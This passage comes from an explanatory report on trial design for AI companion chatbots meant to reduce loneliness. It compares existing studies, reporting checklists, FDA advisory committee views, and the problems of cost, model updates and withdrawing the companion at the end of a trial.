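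The trial does not stop early for success, because novelty alone could produce a large benefit in the first weeks. Stopping would also save little money, because recruitment is over by the time half the participants have reached week 26. The trial does not stop early for lack of benefit either, since a precise null result would be useful.

The analyst analyzes everyone in their assigned group, adjusts for starting scores, and does not know which group is which. The team first tests whether the companion does better than usual care at week 26, and formally tests it against the game only if it does. This order keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. If the companion and a human texting partner are equally effective, groups of this size also give the trial about an 80% chance of showing that the companion is no more than 0.2 standard deviations worse.

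The team should decide before the trial starts what it will conclude from each pattern of results.

| Result | Fair conclusion |
|---|---|
| Companion better than usual care at week 26, but no better than the game | A new daily activity helps, and the companionship adds little |
| Better than the game at week 2, but not at week 26 | The companion's extra appeal wears off |
| Better than the game at week 26, but not at week 39 | It helps for as long as people use it |
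| Better than the game at weeks 26 and 39 | It gives a durable benefit |
| Less loneliness, but also less contact with other people | People may be trading one kind of company for another |

A non-significant difference is not enough to show that an AI companion is no better than the control. With 393 people per group, a confidence interval extends about 0.14 either side of the estimate, so a result near zero would rule out a benefit of 0.2.

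### How existing trials score

The table checks the main trials against five of the requirements. All of the trials met the requirement to measure loneliness or symptoms as well as usage. The table leaves out blinded raters, because chatbot users almost always rated themselves, and expectations, because a trial's design doesn't show whether anyone asked about them. "No" means that the researchers didn't meet the requirement or that nothing suggests they did. The table includes the PARO trial for comparison.

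| Trial | Equally new, matched activity | Person or ordinary alternative | Measured at three months or later | Measured after withdrawal | Contact with people or dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily use | No | No | No | No | No |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Partly: word games | Yes: word games | No | Partly: a later survey, without loneliness | Yes |
| Li, Dunn and colleagues | Partly: a very short diary | Yes: a fellow student | No | No | Partly: whether pairs stayed in touch |
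| Fang and colleagues | Yes: other versions of ChatGPT | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lu and Guo | No | Yes: counselling and classes | Yes: five months | No | Partly: social anxiety |
| Therabot | No | No | No | No | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes: cooler versions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes: one day without AI | No | Partly: existing users | Yes | Yes |
| Moyle and colleagues, PARO | Yes: a disabled seal | Partly: usual care | Partly: ten weeks of use | Yes: week 15 | Partly: social use of the seal |

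A claim of lasting benefit needs both a closely matched control activity and at least three months of use, and no trial in the table has both. Zhao's experiment comes closest, but it was mostly a study of people using ChatGPT for work.

Some trials, including those by De Freitas's team and by Guingrich and Graziano, also left people who quit out of the analysis.

A low score is not a criticism of a trial designed to answer a different question. Kirk's team studied how warmth affects attachment, and their design was well suited to that. The Therabot researchers ran a first trial of a new treatment, for which a waitlist control is common. The problem comes when other people cite these trials as evidence that companions have lasting benefits.

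### What reporting rules and regulators ask for

CONSORT 2025 is the current version of the main checklist for reporting randomised trials. Under an extension for non-drug treatments, researchers should describe the comparison in as much detail as the treatment, and explain how they limited bias if blinding wasn't possible. Under another extension, published in 2020 for trials of AI, researchers should state which version of the algorithm they used and how they analysed its errors.

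These rules cover only reporting, so a trial with a waitlist control and a one-week follow-up can comply with all of them. They still help, because readers can spot a weak comparison only if the authors describe it. A report on a companion trial should also give the chatbot's instructions, the number of reminders it sent, the time each group spent on its activity and the date of every model update.

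The FDA goes further, because it judges whether medical devices work. *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), its briefing paper for the November meeting, notes that people in behavioural health studies often improve on a placebo. Trials therefore typically match the control to the device "in all aspects, except for the specific therapeutic element", including similar content and comparable time on task. The paper also suggests testing the blinding procedures before the main trial.

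This is close to the matched activity in the model trial, but it is hard to apply to a companion, because conversation is most of what a companion offers. Law360 reported that Pamela Scott, an FDA official, told the committee the agency wanted advice on what control arms would be reasonable and how to blind a chatbot study.

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the committee felt waitlist controls "may not be ideal" and that the link between engagement and clinical outcomes may not be well understood. For versions sold without a prescription, the committee wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period. The minutes add that trials should measure daily functioning as well as symptoms, and that companies should watch for overuse after a product goes on sale. Neither summary mentions measuring patients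 again after treatment stops.

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency's page for it says the paper is not guidance, even in draft, and does not set out what evidence the agency expects. The law firm Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

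According to Covington, the FDA asks in the paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. This could be a problem for AI companions, because monitoring can catch dangerous replies but can't establish a benefit without a comparison group. A company could create one by switching a feature off for a random half of its users and surveying both halves, including the people who quit.

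The paper also rates risk partly by the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. That makes sense for a program that suggests a dose of medicine. But a companion whose replies were all kind and accurate could still do harm if its user stopped seeing friends, and it is unclear where that harm would fit in the rating.

Most companions may never face these questions because of how the FDA defines its remit. It regulates products intended to diagnose or treat a disease or affect the body, and exempts software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. Many developers deliberately present chatbots as wellness or "companionship" tools to avoid having them classified as medical devices, according to Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). The FDA updated its guidance on low-risk wellness products in January 2026, but Covington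 says the August paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices. MedTech Dive reported after the paper came out that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

Speakers at the November meeting disagreed about whether this is a problem. Sneha Dave, who runs the patient group Generation Patient, wanted the FDA to regulate companions as medical devices because many young people with chronic illnesses use them for mental health support. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a support app called Ash, argued that well-designed wellness products carry little risk and that existing rules are enough. Whoever is right about safety, a company that advertises that its companion reduces loneliness needs the same evidence for that claim whether the product is called a medical device or a wellness product.

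### "Such trials cost too much"

Zhao and colleagues offered each participant $22.25 for completing the surveys, on top of the bonus for giving up AI. If all 625 had earned the full amount, payments would have totaled about $40,000, or $64 each. The model trial lasts much longer, and paying its 2,000 participants $100 each would cost $200,000. Salaries, interviewers and clinicians would probably cost several times more.

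That is too much for most start-ups, but they can run a crossover trial with about 200 people and advertise comfort instead of lasting benefit. A large company can afford the full trial, and public funders could pay for trials of the most popular products. At the November meeting, Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen asked for public funding so that the industry would have less influence.

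Insurers also have reasons to want better evidence. Bradley Karlin, of the US research agency ARPA-H, told the committee that insurers want measurable outcomes and eventual savings, and worry that generative AI tools will promote engagement without clinical value. One trial of 2,000 people could cost less than ten small ones, and ten small trials with waitlists would not answer the question even if their results were pooled carefully.

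### "The model will have changed before the trial ends"

The most serious practical objection is that the chatbot may change before the trial is finished. The model trial would publish its results in late 2029, about two years after its first participant began talking to the chatbot. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the FDA committee that evaluating systems that change constantly is nearly impossible. The changes also affect qualities that matter here, such as relationship-seeking, for which scores rose by nearly a point a year on a ten-point scale among the 100 models that Kirk's team compared.

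Researchers can at least stop the model from changing during the trial. Kirk's team used a downloadable model, so no company could alter it partway through. If a trial has to use a commercial product, the companion and the game should run on the same model and change on the same day.

Some results will also apply after the tested model is replaced, because a trial that switches warmth or memory on and off tests a feature that later products will share. If warmth has no lasting effect on loneliness in one capable model, the maker of a warmer one would need to explain why its product should be different. A better model could still succeed where an older one failed, so a null result should lower expectations for the next version but not rule out a benefit.

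A platform trial deals with change more directly. It runs continuously with permanent comparison groups, while researchers add new companions and drop old ones. They compare each companion's users only with people in the comparison groups who joined during the same period. This saves the cost of setting up a new trial for each companion, but the platform needs funding for years.

For smaller updates, the FDA already uses predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes in advance what it will change and how it will check the changes. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work on Therabot, told the committee that developers should test their own models continuously and that the FDA should audit the process. That is practical, but companies would have to test more than whether users like the new version. Testing only that would favour changes that make it more appealing, and appeal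 was a poor guide to health in Kirk's trial. Patricia Areán, a psychologist who also spoke at the meeting, said that any new therapeutic strategy that emerges in a chatbot needs its own trial.

### "Withholding support is unfair"

Nobody yet knows whether a companion gives lonely people lasting help, so assigning some participants to usual care doesn't deny them something known to work. They keep whatever support they had and can still download a companion themselves, and the other three groups in the model trial get something new. Researchers should ask participants in every group about other chatbots they use, because if many people in the usual-care group used Replika, the comparison would hide a real benefit.

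One alternative is a stepped-wedge trial, which Areán described to the committee. Every care home or clinic eventually gets the product, in random order. This can seem fairer, and it suits a service that has to introduce a product gradually anyway. But as with any waiting list, the last sites to start have the product only briefly, and once they have it, nobody is left to compare with. The design is therefore weakest at measuring lasting benefit.

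Taking the companion away at week 26 raises a harder ethical problem, because some participants will have grown attached to it. The team should tell everyone the closing date at the start, remind them as it approaches, and have a clinician check on people who are struggling. How the chatbot says goodbye may also matter. In Kirk's trial, 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

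Participants who can't bear to stop should be free to keep the companion, and the team should still count them in their original group. If many keep it, the week-39 results will be weaker evidence about life without a companion, but the number who refuse to stop will be evidence about dependence.

People with advanced dementia can't agree to a closing date or remember a warning about one. Moyle's team got written consent from each resident or a relative, and also asked the resident for verbal assent at every session. Some residents still got upset when the assistant took the seal away. If researchers claim only that the seal comforts residents, they don't need to withdraw it permanently to test that, and a home whose residents enjoy it can keep it.
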